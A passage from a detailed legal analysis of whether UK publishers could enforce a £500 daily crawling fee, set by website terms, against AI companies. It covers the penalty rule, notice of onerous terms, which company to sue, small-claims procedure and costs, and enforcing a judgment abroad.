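Penske relied on an unwritten promise by Google to send readers. MOW relies on a written notice and a visitor's promise to pay, so the dismissal does not settle whether such a notice is binding. It does suggest that years of crawling alone are poor evidence of an agreement. Google's crawler behaves much the same before and after a publisher adds the contract, so the publisher would have to rely on the notice to show that Google agreed to pay.

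### The open-web objection

Some people object to using a notice to charge for access to public pages, because they think a publisher that puts information on the open web should not be able to control what everyone does with it afterwards. Skyscanner made a version of this argument in *Ryanair Designated Activity Company v Skyscanner Ltd & ORS* (2020), saying that the term "screen-scraping" was meant to demonise the lawful use of data that Ryanair had voluntarily put in the public domain. The Irish High Court left that question for the trial.

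The objection is strongest for facts. Copyright leaves facts free so that others can report, compare and build on them. If terms linked in a website's footer could override that, a company could charge journalists for checking its published prices, or a politician could charge critics for quoting old promises from a campaign website. Large AI companies could afford to pay or fight such claims, but small search engines, archives and researchers often could not.

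Publishers reply that making a page public does not give it away to every business. A review costs money to produce, and the contract leaves personal reading and ordinary search free. Tony Farrelly of F-At, which publishes road.cc, told Ponsford that AI systems cannot ride a bike or describe "from first-hand experience how it handles in traffic", yet AI companies use the words of people who can. A contract also binds only those who accept it. Under ordinary contract principles, someone who learns a fact from a friend or another website owes the publisher nothing, even though MOW's wording tries to cover "indirect" access.

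The publishers are right that AI companies like OpenAI are not in the same position as ordinary readers, but the contract also charges a helicopter broker reading at work and an archive preserving the page. A contract that charged only companies collecting pages for AI systems, and only after a direct warning, would answer most of the open-web objection. It would also give the publisher a better chance of persuading a judge that the company had agreed to pay.

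## Whether a court would enforce the £500 fee

Even if a judge finds that an AI company accepted a publisher's terms, the company may not have to pay the £500. It can argue that the publisher gave too little warning of such a large charge, or that the £500 is a penalty. English courts won't enforce a sum payable for breaking a contract if the sum is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects.

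The penalty rule does not apply to prices. In *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), which the UK Supreme Court decided together with the parking case *ParkingEye v Beavis*, Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption said that judges review the remedy for breaking a bargain, not the fairness of the bargain itself. A hotel can charge £500 for a room worth £50, and a guest who books it owes £500. But if the hotel bans smoking and charges a guest £500 for smoking, a judge can ask whether the sum is out of proportion to the hotel's interest in clean rooms.

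### Whether the £500 is really a price

MOW wrote the fee as a price that every visitor owes unless the waiver applies, but the Supreme Court said that classification depends on "the substance of the term", whatever label the parties chose.

Two clauses in the copy on Helicopter Investor's website make the £500 look less like a price. Clause 7.1 bans scraping without written permission, so an AI company isn't free to scrape and pay. Under clause 2.6, paying doesn't give the company any right to use the content. In the parking case, the judges decided that £85 was not the price of a longer stay, partly because the driver got no fixed period of extra parking for it. MOW's fee does cover a fixed 24 hours, but it is unclear what an AI company may do in that time.

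The fee looks even more like a penalty when a search engine loses its waiver. The closest case concerns a London shop that the fashion company Vivienne Westwood rented. The lease set the rent at £110,000 a year, but the landlord agreed in a side letter to accept less. If the tenant broke any term, the landlord could charge the full rent as if the side letter had never existed. The tenant missed a payment in 2015, and the landlord demanded the full rent.

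The High Court held in 2017 that this was a penalty. As Bird & Bird's *Obligations under lease were out of all proportion to landlord's legitimate interests* explains, the judge thought the lower rent was the real bargain and called the clause a "blunt instrument". It imposed the same increase for small and serious breaches, applied to past as well as future rent, and let the landlord claim damages too. MOW's contract has all three features. Any non-compliance ends the waiver, the fee becomes due for visits already made, and clause 12.8 preserves the publisher's other remedies.

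A publisher could rely instead on the Cavendish half of the 2015 judgment. Talal El Makdessi and a fellow shareholder had sold a controlling stake in an advertising group and promised not to compete with it. If Makdessi broke the promise, he would lose the last two instalments of the price. The court treated this as an adjustment to the price, not a penalty. A publisher could argue that a search engine likewise earns free access by keeping to the terms. But the court gave weight to the fact that Makdessi and the buyer had negotiated for six months with the help of experienced lawyers, whereas Google has negotiated nothing with the publishers.

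Rosewell told MediaCat that use of the information, not access, creates the breach, but that remark may harm the case less than it seems. The Supreme Court said that whether a clause is penal "cannot depend on evidence of actual intention", so a judge would focus on the contract itself. Under the June wording, a judge would probably apply the penalty rule to a search engine that lost its waiver. It is less clear whether the rule would apply to a visit from OpenAI's training crawler, which never qualified for the waiver.

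### The bill for 47 photographs

The leading case on steep charges in small print is *Interfoto Picture Library Ltd v Stiletto Visual Programmes Ltd*, which the Court of Appeal decided in November 1987. Stiletto, an advertising agency that had not dealt with Interfoto before, telephoned to ask about photographs. Interfoto sent 47 transparencies with a delivery note that listed nine printed conditions. Condition 2 required Stiletto to return the transparencies within 14 days or pay £5 a day, plus VAT, for each one it kept longer.

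Nobody at Stiletto read the conditions. The agency returned the pictures about four weeks later, and Interfoto billed it £3,783.50. This was £5 a day for each of 47 pictures over 14 days, or £3,290, plus VAT at 15 per cent. The trial judge ordered Stiletto to pay.

The Court of Appeal reversed that decision. It held that a contract existed but did not include the holding fee, because Interfoto had not done enough to draw Stiletto's attention to such an unusual charge. The court instead allowed Interfoto a reasonable charge of £3.50 per picture per week. This came to £329 for the two extra weeks, a tenth of the original bill before VAT.

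Lord Justice Dillon called Interfoto's fee "exorbitant" and thought Stiletto would have had "a strong case" that it was a penalty. Stiletto had not raised that argument, so the court did not decide it. Lord Justice Bingham assumed, "somewhat reluctantly", that the fee would have been enforceable if Interfoto had given fair notice.

Businesses can still use this defence when the terms are on a website. Lewis Silkin's *Onerous term not incorporated into a contract and was a penalty anyway* (2021) describes a care company that signed an order for 800 mobile phone connections and cancelled before the supplier had connected them. The order form referred to terms on the supplier's website, and those terms imposed an "administration charge" of £225 per connection, or £180,000 in total. The High Court refused to enforce the charge, both for lack of notice and because it was a penalty. Norton Rose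 Fulbright's *A warning on incorporating standard terms by reference* advises suppliers to point out a particularly burdensome clause even if it is standard in the industry. An AI company has a stronger position than the care company because it hasn't signed anything.

### The £85 parking charge

The owner of a retail park in Chelmsford offered two hours' free parking and hired ParkingEye to manage the car park. About 20 large signs warned that anyone who stayed longer would have to pay £85. Barry Beavis parked there on 15 April 2013 and left after two hours and 56 minutes. ParkingEye demanded £85, or £50 if he paid within 14 days. He ignored its letters, and ParkingEye sued him in the county court.

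Beavis argued that the charge was a penalty and unfair to consumers. He lost in the county court and the Court of Appeal, and then by six to one in the UK Supreme Court. Lord Toulson dissented because of the consumer protection rules, which would not help an AI company.

The court upheld ParkingEye's £85 charge even though the company admitted that the charge was payable for breach and that it lost nothing when drivers overstayed. The judges accepted that the shops had a legitimate interest in freeing up parking spaces for their customers, and that ParkingEye had one in earning income to run the scheme. They saw nothing wrong with using the charge to deter overstaying.

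They also compared the £85 with what others charged. Outside London, official guidelines capped councils' parking penalties at £50 or £70 depending on the offence, and ParkingEye's trade association expected its members to justify any charge above £100. Many drivers used the car park knowing about the charge, which was some evidence that it was reasonable. But the court warned that ParkingEye could not charge "whatever it liked".

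The table compares both charges with MOW's fee when a publisher gives notice only by linking to the contract in robots.txt.

| | Interfoto's holding fee | ParkingEye's charge | The £500 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | £5 per picture per day, ten times the rate the court allowed | £85, not far above council penalties | £500 per company per day, with no established rate to compare |
| Prominence | One of nine conditions on a delivery note | In large print on about 20 signs | In clause 4.3 of a document behind a link |
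| What it protects | The library's chance to hire the pictures out again | Spaces for shoppers and the cost of the scheme | Licence income, readers and server capacity |
| Who has to pay | An advertising agency dealing with the library for the first time | A motorist | A large company that may never have contacted the publisher |

The £500 fee is much closer in size and prominence to Interfoto's fee than to ParkingEye's, which weakens the publishers' case. Their interest in charging is at least as strong as ParkingEye's, since AI companies' copying can lose them readers and licence income, whereas Beavis's 56-minute overstay cost ParkingEye nothing. A letter stating the price would solve the lack of notice, but the size of the fee would remain a problem.

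A large fee can become normal in a trade. The High Court's *Photolibrary Group Ltd v Burda Senator Verlag GmbH* (2008) concerned 1,865 garden photographs that allegedly went missing between Germany and London. The suppliers' delivery notes set a fee of £450 to £750 for each lost picture, £1,085,100 in total. The judge found that fees at this level were standard and not particularly onerous. Maitland Chambers' *Photolibrary Group Ltd & Ors v Burda Senator Verlag GMBH* notes that the fees were plain on the front of the delivery notes and that the magazine publishers knew about them. The publishers had paid one supplier £500 for a lost picture in 1996.

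The judge left the penalty argument for a later hearing, so the case supports publishers only on the question of notice. The fees also compensated photographers for losing an original, whereas a publisher still has its article after a crawler scrapes it. Still, if AI companies started paying £500 invoices, the fee would look less unusual with each payment.

### What would justify £500

The extra cost of serving bots is far below £500 a day. Dicker said other small publishers faced thousands of pounds a year in additional hosting charges. Suppose bots add £10,000 a year to Trusted Reviews' hosting bill. That is about £27 a day in total, or £2.11 a day for each of the 13 companies mentioned in Ponsford's article, if they share the load equally. An outage would cost more, but outages don't happen on most days.

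A publisher can make a stronger case for the fee by pointing to the cost of producing an article. If a reviewer costs £200 a day and spends ten days testing a phone, the review costs £2,000, and one £500 fee recovers a quarter of that. But the publisher still has the review after a bot copies it, and can still earn money from readers. The fee is also the same whether the company copies the phone review or a short news item that took half an hour to write.

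An AI company would prefer to compare the fee with what AI developers already pay for web content. Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl scheme lets publishers charge AI companies for crawling. Conroy's *Making AI search smarter* describes Cloudflare's experiments with charging per use instead, but gives no prices. Brave has a published price for access to web content through a search index, which Novaknown reported as $5 per 1,000 searches, or half a cent per search.

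If the 13 companies account equally for the 200,000 daily bot requests at Trusted Reviews, each makes about 15,400 a day. At Brave's price per search, those requests would be worth $77, or £58 at $1.33 to the pound. The £500 fee is almost nine times as much, close to the tenfold gap in Interfoto's case. A company would have to make 133,000 requests a day for them to be worth £500. On a small trade site where a bot fetches 100 pages a day, the requests would be worth 38p.

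Many of those requests may also be worthless to the AI company. Conroy says more than half of crawling by well-behaved bots refetches unchanged pages. If the company paid only for new material, the £58 would fall below £29. But he also points out that a company can crawl a page once and then cite it in thousands of answers, so the number of requests may greatly understate an article's value.

Brave's price is probably too low to be a fair comparison for the £500 fee. Brave charges it for a search service, and the newspapers suing Brave say the company copied their articles without permission. A business that gets its material free can sell it cheaply. A licence between a publisher of similar size and an AI company would be a better comparison, if a publisher could get hold of one.

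The publisher's best legal argument relies on a 1915 House of Lords decision about Dunlop, the tyre manufacturer. Dunlop made its dealers promise to pay £5 for every tyre, cover or tube they sold below its list price. The Lords upheld the charge, even though Dunlop lost nothing directly when a dealer sold one tyre too cheaply. Lord Atkinson reasoned that Dunlop had to protect its whole trade from undercutting. A publisher can similarly argue that one copied review costs it little, but that nobody will buy a licence if AI companies can keep taking articles for free.

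That argument should persuade a judge that the publisher has a legitimate interest in charging well above its immediate loss, but it doesn't justify charging the same £500 for a national review site and a hobby blog that has never sold a licence. The company's wealth doesn't justify it either. The Supreme Court quoted an earlier judge's view that the question is "exactly the same" for a millionaire and a poor man. If the penalty rule applies, a large site with heavy bot traffic and a licensing business has a reasonable chance of defending £500 a day, but a small site with neither would probably lose.

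The publisher should work out its reasons for the fee before posting it, because a judge will assess whether it was a penalty when the contract was made. MOW's suggestion of £500 is a weak reason for charging that amount. Bird & Bird recommend keeping a record of the interests a clause protects and the figures behind it. For a publisher, that could be a page listing its hosting costs, the cost of a typical article and any licence fees it has received.

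### What the publisher could recover without the fee

The Supreme Court confirmed that a penalty is wholly unenforceable and that judges can't reduce it to a smaller sum. If the judge decides that £500 is a penalty, the publisher can still claim ordinary damages, which are meant to put it in the position it would have been in if the company had kept to the contract.

If the AI company had obeyed clause 7.1, it would not have scraped the site, and the publisher would have saved a little on hosting and kept any readers it lost to the company's AI answers. If each visit earned 2p in advertising, the publisher would need to prove 25,000 lost visits to recover £500. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, Google's summaries reduced clicks to outside websites by 0.25 per search. At that rate, it would take 100,000 searches to lose 25,000 visits, even if every lost click would have gone to this publisher.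 A publisher that can prove a breach but no loss gets only a token sum.

If the fee fails for lack of notice instead, the judge might allow a reasonable charge, as the Court of Appeal did for Interfoto. But Stiletto knew it had borrowed pictures from a commercial library. An AI company would argue that everyone else could read the page for free, so a reasonable charge would be zero.

A notional licence fee, the amount that a willing publisher and a willing user would have agreed in advance, would be worth more. It is a common measure of damages for copyright infringement. In *Tipping v Smith* (2026), in the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court, the photographer Andrew Tipping sued Mark Smith, who had posted pictures of old car magazine pages on Facebook and Instagram to build an audience for his reunion shows. Tipping asked for £37.50 for each of 1,432 posts, an eighth of his £300 daily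 rate. Smith said the right fee was zero because other photographers had let him use their pictures for free.

Judge Melissa Clarke agreed with Tipping. He had invoices for £300 to £1,000 a day, and the one other photographer whose terms were in evidence had allowed free use only for non-commercial purposes. The judge awarded £56,850, although 1,432 posts at £37.50 each come to £53,700. Tipping had earlier sent Smith an invoice for more than £100,000, calculated by a different method, and the lower claim was easier to justify.

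Tipping won a claim for copyright infringement, which MOW's plan is meant to avoid having to prove. A notional fee is harder to get for a breach of contract alone. In One Step v Morris-Garner (2018), the Supreme Court limited it to cases in which the breach deprives the claimant of a valuable asset, such as control over intellectual property or confidential information. A publisher could argue that it lost control of its articles. That would be harder to argue if the AI company took only facts, such as a phone's battery life, from a public page.

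Either way, the publisher would need evidence of what people pay for its work. A syndication invoice for £40 would be better evidence than the £500 fee in MOW's contract, because a customer agreed to pay the £40.

### Choosing a different fee

A publisher worried about the penalty rule can set a lower fee in its own terms. If Trusted Reviews charged £50 a day, its fee would be slightly below the £58 in the Brave comparison. A judge would be less likely to call that a penalty, and the AI company would find it harder to complain about a lack of notice. A company that visited every day would still owe £1,500 after 30 days and £18,250 after a year. But a single visit would hardly be worth suing over, because the court fee for a claim that small is £35.

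A fee of 1p per page would match use more closely. The company making 15,400 requests a day would owe £154 a day, and one that fetched a single page would owe 1p. To charge this way, the publisher would need carefully written terms of its own, because MOW's contract charges by the day. Raising the flat fee to £5,000 would make every problem worse.

Changing what the company gets for its money may help more than changing the amount. The publisher could let AI crawlers in for £500 a day and state that the payment covers using that day's pages to answer users' questions. The £500 would then be a real price, and the penalty rule would not apply, however high it was. The publisher would still have to give fair notice, and it would have to give up its copyright claims over the use the company had paid for. MOW's contract currently preserves those claims.

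## Claiming the money and collecting it

If an AI company ignores an invoice, the publisher can sue it in the county court without hiring a lawyer. The procedure is cheap and fairly simple when the debtor has an address in England or Wales. But the companies publishers most want to bill are American, and several claimants have lost cases because they sued a London subsidiary instead.

### Which company to sue

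Google UK Limited is probably the wrong defendant for a British publisher, though it looks like the obvious one. In *Ali Ansari v Google UK Limited & Ors* (2022), Ansari sued Google UK, Google Ireland and the American company Google LLC over search results that he said infringed his copyright and privacy. Google's solicitor gave evidence that Google UK provides no online services, does not operate Google Search and makes no contracts with its users. It does sales support, marketing, engineering, human resources, finance and communications.

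Ansari's lawyers replied that Google LLC owned Google UK and that both companies were parties to the lease of the London office, so they must share space and staff. Master Pester, the High Court judge, ended the claim against Google UK. The companies are separate in law, and he held that sharing an office would not make one liable for the other's actions.

He also reviewed three earlier cases in which people without lawyers had made the same mistake. In one, Richardson sued for libel over a fake Facebook profile and a blog post. According to Wilson (2015), she lost after ignoring warnings from the defendants' solicitors that neither Facebook UK nor Google UK was responsible for the material. In a 2018 case, a judge refused an injunction because the claimant had served the papers on Google UK instead of the right company.

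None of these was a contract claim, but a publisher suing on a contract would have the same difficulty, because a contract binds only its parties. Helicopter Investor's copy of the contract defines "Google" as every company connected with Google LLC and its parent, Alphabet. That definition can't make Google UK a party if a different company sent the crawler.

The right defendant is the company that runs the crawler. Google's terms of service name Google LLC as the provider for people in the UK, so it is the best candidate for Googlebot. OpenAI has a UK subsidiary, but its terms for UK users have named an American company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC. Neither company's terms are meant to identify who runs its bots, so a publisher should ask in its first letter. If the company's solicitors name a different company in the group, the publisher should check this and correct the name before it files a claim.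 Correcting it later may require a court application, which costs £321 if the other side must be notified.

### The letter and the claim form

The publisher first sends an invoice, then a letter before claim. Under clause 12.4 of the contract, the letter must state the basis of the claim, the number of unlicensed Access Events and the total owed, and give the company at least 14 days to respond. The publisher can skip the letter only if the matter is urgent or the company might destroy evidence. Even then, the publisher would do better to send one, because judges expect it.

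Money Claim Online, the government website Ponsford suggested for filing claims, accepts a claim only if the defendant has an address for service in England or Wales. The Ministry of Justice's rules for the site otherwise suit publishers well, since they allow claims of up to £100,000 against one or two defendants. The centre that handles bulk claims has the same address rule, so a publisher can't avoid it by filing hundreds of claims at once.

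The newer Online Civil Money Claims service has a second obstacle. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 51R* lets a claimant without a lawyer use it only if they believe the defendant won't have one either, which no publisher could honestly believe about Google. The ministry's *193rd Update* moved the service's end date from October 2026 to 6 April 2027.

A publisher suing an American company can still file by post. According to the government guide *Make a court claim for money*, the claimant sends paper form N1 to the Civil National Business Centre in Northampton and pays the same fee as online. The publisher must then serve the claim, which means delivering it to the defendant by a method the court rules allow.

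The publisher should first check whether the American company has registered a UK establishment at Companies House. If it has, the publisher can usually serve the claim at that establishment. The publisher can also ask the company's solicitors to accept service in England. Google LLC and Google Ireland accepted service this way in Ansari's case and did not dispute that the English courts could hear it. A company may be less cooperative if it expects thousands of similar claims.

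### Serving a claim in America

In *Vidall-Hall v Google Inc* (2014), three people sued Google Inc (now Google LLC) over information it had collected about their browsing. Mr Justice Tugendhat noted that they could not serve the company within England and Wales, even though Google UK had offices there, and that they needed the court's permission to serve it abroad.

A publisher may not need the court's permission to serve a claim on an AI company abroad. Since April 2021, the Civil Procedure Rules have let claimants do so without permission if a contract gives the English courts jurisdiction over the claim, as clause 22.2 of the Search-Only Contract does. The publisher files a form stating that it relies on the clause, then serves the papers under the Hague Service Convention, a treaty that covers the UK, Ireland and the United States. An American company has about three weeks to respond,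 compared with two for an English one.

But the company can deny agreeing to clause 22.2 for the same reasons it denies agreeing to pay £500. If it challenges the court's jurisdiction, the publisher has to show a good arguable case that there was a contract before the judge will hear anything else. This is easier than proving the contract at trial, but it means the hardest legal question in the case comes first. Asking for permission to serve the claim abroad instead, which costs £126, doesn't avoid the problem, because the usual ground for permission in a contract claim also depends on there being a contract.

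A challenge at this stage could be expensive, because the limits on legal costs in small claims formally begin only when a judge allocates the case to the small claims track, normally after the defendant files a defence. The Court of Appeal held in *Voice and Script International v Alghafar* (2003) that judges should normally apply those limits to a case that would have gone to that track, even if it ended before allocation. A publisher could argue for the same treatment, but it would have less protection than after allocation.

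### From the company's response to the judgment

A company in England has 14 days after service to file a defence, or 28 days if it first acknowledges the claim. If it does nothing, the publisher can ask for a default judgment, which the court normally enters without examining whether the money is owed. If the company was served abroad without the court's permission, the publisher has to apply to a judge for a default judgment and show that the court has jurisdiction and that it served the claim properly. The application fee is £126.

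If the company disputes a claim of £10,000 or less, both sides must attend free mediation. A court mediator phones each side separately, for up to an hour in total, and tries to negotiate a settlement. A party that doesn't take part risks having its case thrown out or paying the other side's costs.

Mediation may be the most useful stage for the campaign, because Rosewell wants AI companies to negotiate. A small publisher that has never had a reply from OpenAI would at least get to discuss the invoice with someone there. But mediation is confidential, and the company could offer the publisher £500 on condition that the settlement also stayed secret, which would satisfy the publisher without helping anyone else.

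If mediation fails, the case goes to a hearing, usually in a judge's room or a small courtroom. An employee can speak for the publisher. The judge normally decides the same day. If the publisher doesn't pay the hearing fee, the court strikes out the claim automatically.

A small claim can realistically "move in weeks", as PPC Land wrote, if the company pays or fails to respond, but not if it defends the claim. In early 2025, small claims took an average of roughly 50 weeks from filing to trial, according to official statistics. Serving the claim abroad or arguing over jurisdiction would add to that.

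The loser has 21 days to appeal and needs a judge's permission. The fee for a small claims appeal is £151. The loser has to show that the judge's decision was wrong or that the hearing was seriously unfair, rather than argue the whole case again. If the publisher wins, the AI company is likely to appeal, because it would be much more worried about later claims than about this one.

### What a £500 claim and a £10,000 claim cost

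The government raised many court fees on 13 July 2026 but did not change the fees for starting a money claim or for a trial (Gold, 2026, *Civil way*). The table uses those fees, as listed in the government's *Civil court fees (EX50)*, to compare a claim for one Access Event with a claim for 20. The figures assume that the judge allows 8 per cent interest for a year from the day the publisher files.

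| | £500 claim | £10,000 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Access Events | 1 | 20 |
| Fee to start the claim | £50 | £455 |
| Hearing fee | £59 | £346 |
| Total court fees | £109 | £801 |
| Interest for a year | £40 | £800 |
| Due to the publisher if it wins after a year | £649 | £11,601 |
| Court fees lost if it loses | £109 | £801 |

The publisher should check the fee for starting a claim before adding interest for the period before it files, because the fee depends on the debt plus the interest. If a £500 invoice is 60 days overdue, the interest is £6.58, which takes the claim above £500 and raises the fee from £50 to £70. The publisher would be risking another £20 to claim £6.58. On £10,000, the interest for 60 days is £131.51, and the fee rises from £455 to £506.57. The publisher would recover the extra fee if it won.

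If court fees were the only cost, a £500 claim would be worth bringing with an 18 per cent chance of winning and collecting, and a £10,000 claim with a 7 per cent chance. But somebody also has to prepare the evidence and attend the hearing. Suppose this takes 20 hours of an employee's time at £25 an hour, or £500, and the publisher can't recover any of it. The £10,000 claim would then need a 12 per cent chance to be worthwhile. The £500 claim would gain the publisher at most £40 in interest, so a publisher would bring it only for publicity or to put pressure on the company.

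Cheap legal help is available. *UK freelancer recovers unpaid fee with AI in landmark case* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes how Garfield AI, a law firm that uses AI to pursue debts, helped a freelance HR consultant win £7,000 for £400 in legal fees. The firm prepared the documents and four witness statements, and a human barrister appeared in court. It charges as little as £2 for a polite reminder and around £50 for help filing a claim. A publisher could use such a service for the paperwork, but would also have to prove that the crawler's owner agreed to a contract, which is much harder than chasing a client for an unpaid fee.

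The losing side in a small claim pays the winner's court fees and some capped expenses, such as a witness's travel and lost earnings, but doesn't normally pay for the winner's lawyers. So if OpenAI sent a barrister to defend a £500 claim and won, the publisher would not normally pay for the barrister.

A judge can order one side to pay more of the other's costs if it has behaved unreasonably. Clauses 12.4 and 12.6 of the contract let a publisher rely on a company's silence, or its refusal to supply the information demanded, as evidence of this. But the judge decides what is unreasonable, whatever the contract says. In *Dammermann v Lanyon Bowdler* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that conduct is unreasonable only if it has no reasonable explanation. A company has a very good explanation for refusing to hand over its training logs in a dispute about £500. Ignoring every letter and then failing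 to attend would be harder to excuse. The rule also applies to publishers, so one that kept suing Google UK after the company's solicitors had explained the mistake could have to pay their fees.

### When a case leaves the small claims track

Claims of up to £10,000 usually go to the small claims track, but the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Resolution of Small Claims* (2022) says the track is meant for "straightforward cases". The judge also considers how complex a case is, according to the legal information website Advicenow. Other factors include how much the outcome matters to people outside the case.

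An AI company could use both factors by pointing out that English law on browsewrap is unsettled and that hundreds of publishers are waiting for the result. This argument gets stronger the more MOW's campaign succeeds. The publisher can reply that the debt is £500 and the facts are simple. It can also offer to rely on one verified visit and one notice, so that the judge doesn't need an expert on how language models work. A judge might well keep such a case on the small claims track, but would be more likely to move a £10,000 claim that relies on contested evidence about retrieval to another track.

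On the fast track, the hearing fee would be £619, more than a £500 debt itself. The loser would also have to contribute to the winner's legal costs, probably several thousand pounds. A publisher that finds this too risky should withdraw before the case leaves the small claims track, because a claimant that drops a case normally owes the other side's costs on every track except small claims.

A case can also move because it involves intellectual property. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 63*, intellectual property claims go to the multi-track, the track for the most complex cases. The main exception is the small claims track of the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court (IPEC), where the photographer Andrew Tipping won his case. That track takes claims for up to £10,000, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Work of the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court* says costs orders on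 it are also "highly restricted". If the defendant objects to that track in its defence, a judge decides whether the claim stays there or goes to the multi-track, where the loser may have to pay up to £60,000 in costs.

A publisher could not take a claim for the £500 debt alone to IPEC. According to the World Intellectual Property Organization's *An International Guide*, the court hears contract claims only if they are connected with an intellectual property claim. To stay in the ordinary county court, the publisher should claim only the debt and not mention copyright or database rights. The AI company may still raise them, for example by arguing that it was entitled to quote the article, and the judge might then transfer the case to a court that deals with intellectual property. The Ministry of Justice's *196th Update* lists nine county court centres that can hear such cases, in addition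 to London's specialist courts and their regional branches. The nine include Central London, Manchester, Bristol and Cardiff.

### Dividing a large debt into small claims

Clause 12.3 lets the publisher bring "successive claims" for separate batches of visits. To collect the £182,500 due for a year of daily visits, it could file 18 claims for £10,000 and one for £2,500. The court fees would come to £14,714 if every claim reached a hearing, compared with £10,459 for a single large case. The publisher would pay £4,255 more in fees to avoid the risk of paying the company's lawyers.

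The contract makes each Access Event a separate debt, which gives the publisher some support for bringing separate claims. However, an English court can stop a claimant from bringing repeated claims over a single dispute. The judge could combine the 19 claims and move them to a higher track, or hear one and suspend the rest. If the publisher had divided the debt only to avoid the £10,000 limit, the judge might throw out the later claims as an abuse of process. The judge might also find the publisher's conduct unreasonable, and it could then lose its protection against paying the other side's legal costs.

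Losing the first claim would also damage the others. If a judge decides that a notice did not bind OpenAI, the same publisher normally can't reargue that question against OpenAI over later visits. A publisher that sues for the debt and later sues for copyright infringement over the same article may have to explain why it didn't bring both claims together. Clause 2.10 reserves the right to bring them separately, but a contract can't override the court's power to prevent abuse.

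The safest course is to bring one claim for a clear group of visits, all made after the company received a letter, and wait for the result. PPC Land quoted a LinkedIn comment describing a much larger scenario, in which 500 publishers each file a £10,000 claim every month. Separate publishers are entitled to bring separate claims, so this isn't an abuse in itself. But filing would cost them £227,500 a month in total, plus another £173,000 if every case reached a hearing. The courts would probably choose a few test cases and suspend the others, so most publishers would have paid the £455 filing fee for a suspended claim.

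### Bailiffs and the £5,500 sleep pods

If the company doesn't pay after a judgment, the publisher has to choose a method of enforcement and pay a further fee, which it can normally add to the debt. The Ministry of Justice's *Court and tribunal fees* lists the fees that have applied since July 2026.

| Method | Fee | Main difficulty with an American company |
|---|---|---|
| County court bailiffs, for debts up to £5,000 | £96 | They can take only the debtor's own goods |
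| High Court enforcement officers, for £600 or more | £82 | The same |
| Order against a bank account or money owed by someone else | £139 | The bank or other person must be in England or Wales |
| Charge on land | £139 | The debtor must have an interest in property here |
| Questioning a company officer in court | £69 | The court can't summon an officer who is abroad |

In the article, Ponsford imagined bailiffs taking one of the £5,500 sleep pods from Google's new headquarters in King's Cross, and noted that they could take only "belongings that the debtor owns". If the publisher has a judgment against Google LLC and the pods belong to Google UK, or to a leasing company, the bailiffs can't take them. Ansari's lawyers maintained that Google LLC is a party to the lease of a London office. That would give it some connection with the building, but wouldn't prove that it owns the furniture.

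A publisher could try to avoid this problem by suing Google UK, which probably owns more of what is in the office. But Google UK would argue that it was the wrong defendant, as it did successfully in Ansari's case.

The pod is also worth too much. The Tribunals, Courts and Enforcement Act 2007 generally prevents bailiffs from taking goods worth more than the debt and enforcement costs, unless there aren't enough cheaper goods nearby, and a large office has plenty. For a £500 judgment, the bailiffs would be more likely to take a couple of monitors. They would have to value the goods at what they might fetch at auction, not at what Google paid.

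They probably wouldn't get that far. Bailiffs first give the debtor seven days to pay, and any large company that recognised the debt would pay it. A company that had missed the claim could use that time to ask the court to suspend enforcement (a £16 fee) and to set the judgment aside (a £321 fee).

The court must set aside a default judgment if the publisher obtained it before the company's time to respond had run out, as can happen when the publisher didn't serve the claim properly. Otherwise, the judge may set it aside if the company has a real prospect of defending the claim or there is another good reason, and will consider whether the company acted promptly. An AI company should have little trouble showing a real prospect, given the doubts about whether the contract is binding and whether the £500 is a penalty. A default judgment is therefore useful mainly for getting the company's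 attention, though the company might pay if it decides that £649 isn't worth paying a lawyer to contest.

An order against a bank account would be more effective than bailiffs if the company named in the judgment had an account in England. The publisher could also ask for money that an English customer owes, but only if the customer owes it to that same company. In Ansari's case, Google's solicitor explained that Google Ireland supplied Google Ads to business customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. If it still does, a British advertiser's unpaid bill is owed to Google Ireland, and a publisher with a judgment against Google LLC couldn't claim it.

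An unpaid judgment can also remain on a public register for six years, which may make it harder for a small business to borrow but would not affect Google's ability to raise money. The judgment would be useful to the campaign as publicity, and clause 21.2 of the contract reserves the publisher's right to publicise a case and its outcome.

### Enforcing the judgment in Ireland or the United States

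If the company has no assets to seize in England, the publisher can try to enforce the judgment where the company is based. The publisher first needs a certified copy of the judgment for use abroad, which costs £82.

Ireland matters because many American technology companies run their European business from Dublin. But a judgment against an American company is no more use against its Irish subsidiary than against its British one, so the publisher would need a judgment against the Irish company itself. Ansari's lawyers argued for keeping Google UK in the case partly on the grounds that Brexit might make an English judgment difficult to enforce in Ireland. That concern was reasonable at the time but is less serious now, because a 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments applies between the UK and Ireland to cases begun on or after 1 July 2025.

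The 2019 convention covers contract debts but excludes intellectual property, so a judgment for the £500 fee would be easier to enforce in Ireland than one for copyright infringement. A 2005 convention covers judgments from a court that both parties chose in an exclusive jurisdiction clause, such as clause 22.2. Under the 2005 convention, an Irish judge must accept the facts on which the English court based its jurisdiction, unless that court gave judgment by default. A publisher that won a defended case could therefore enforce the judgment much more easily than one whose opponent never appeared.

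The United States has no treaty with the UK on enforcing court judgments, so the publisher would have to bring a new case in a state court. California, where Google LLC and OpenAI have their headquarters, generally recognises foreign money judgments if they are final and the foreign court had jurisdiction over the defendant. If the company defended the English case on its merits, it would struggle to dispute the English court's jurisdiction. If it did not take part, the publisher would probably have to persuade a Californian judge that the company had agreed to clause 22.2, which could be difficult with browsewrap terms.

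Ansari's lawyers also mentioned that Google asked a federal court in California in 2017 to stop enforcement of a Canadian Supreme Court decision. The Canadian order required Google to remove search results worldwide, which raised questions about free speech and American internet law that a £500 debt does not. Legal fees are a more ordinary obstacle, since an American lawyer could easily charge more than the judgment is worth just to review the file. Enforcement in California makes sense only for a much larger sum, or for several publishers' judgments if they could share the cost.

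A company with hundreds of employees in London may pay a small final judgment rather than be seen avoiding it. Enforcement abroad matters mainly if the company refuses on principle to pay.

### What one win would do for other publishers

A county court judgment does not bind other judges, even those in the same court. If Trusted Reviews won £500 from OpenAI in London, a judge in Leeds could dismiss an identical claim by road.cc the following week. Other publishers might also struggle to find out why the claim succeeded, because a judge in a small claim usually gives brief reasons aloud and the court doesn't normally publish them. The publisher should take careful notes and ask for a transcript if the reasons are likely to help others.

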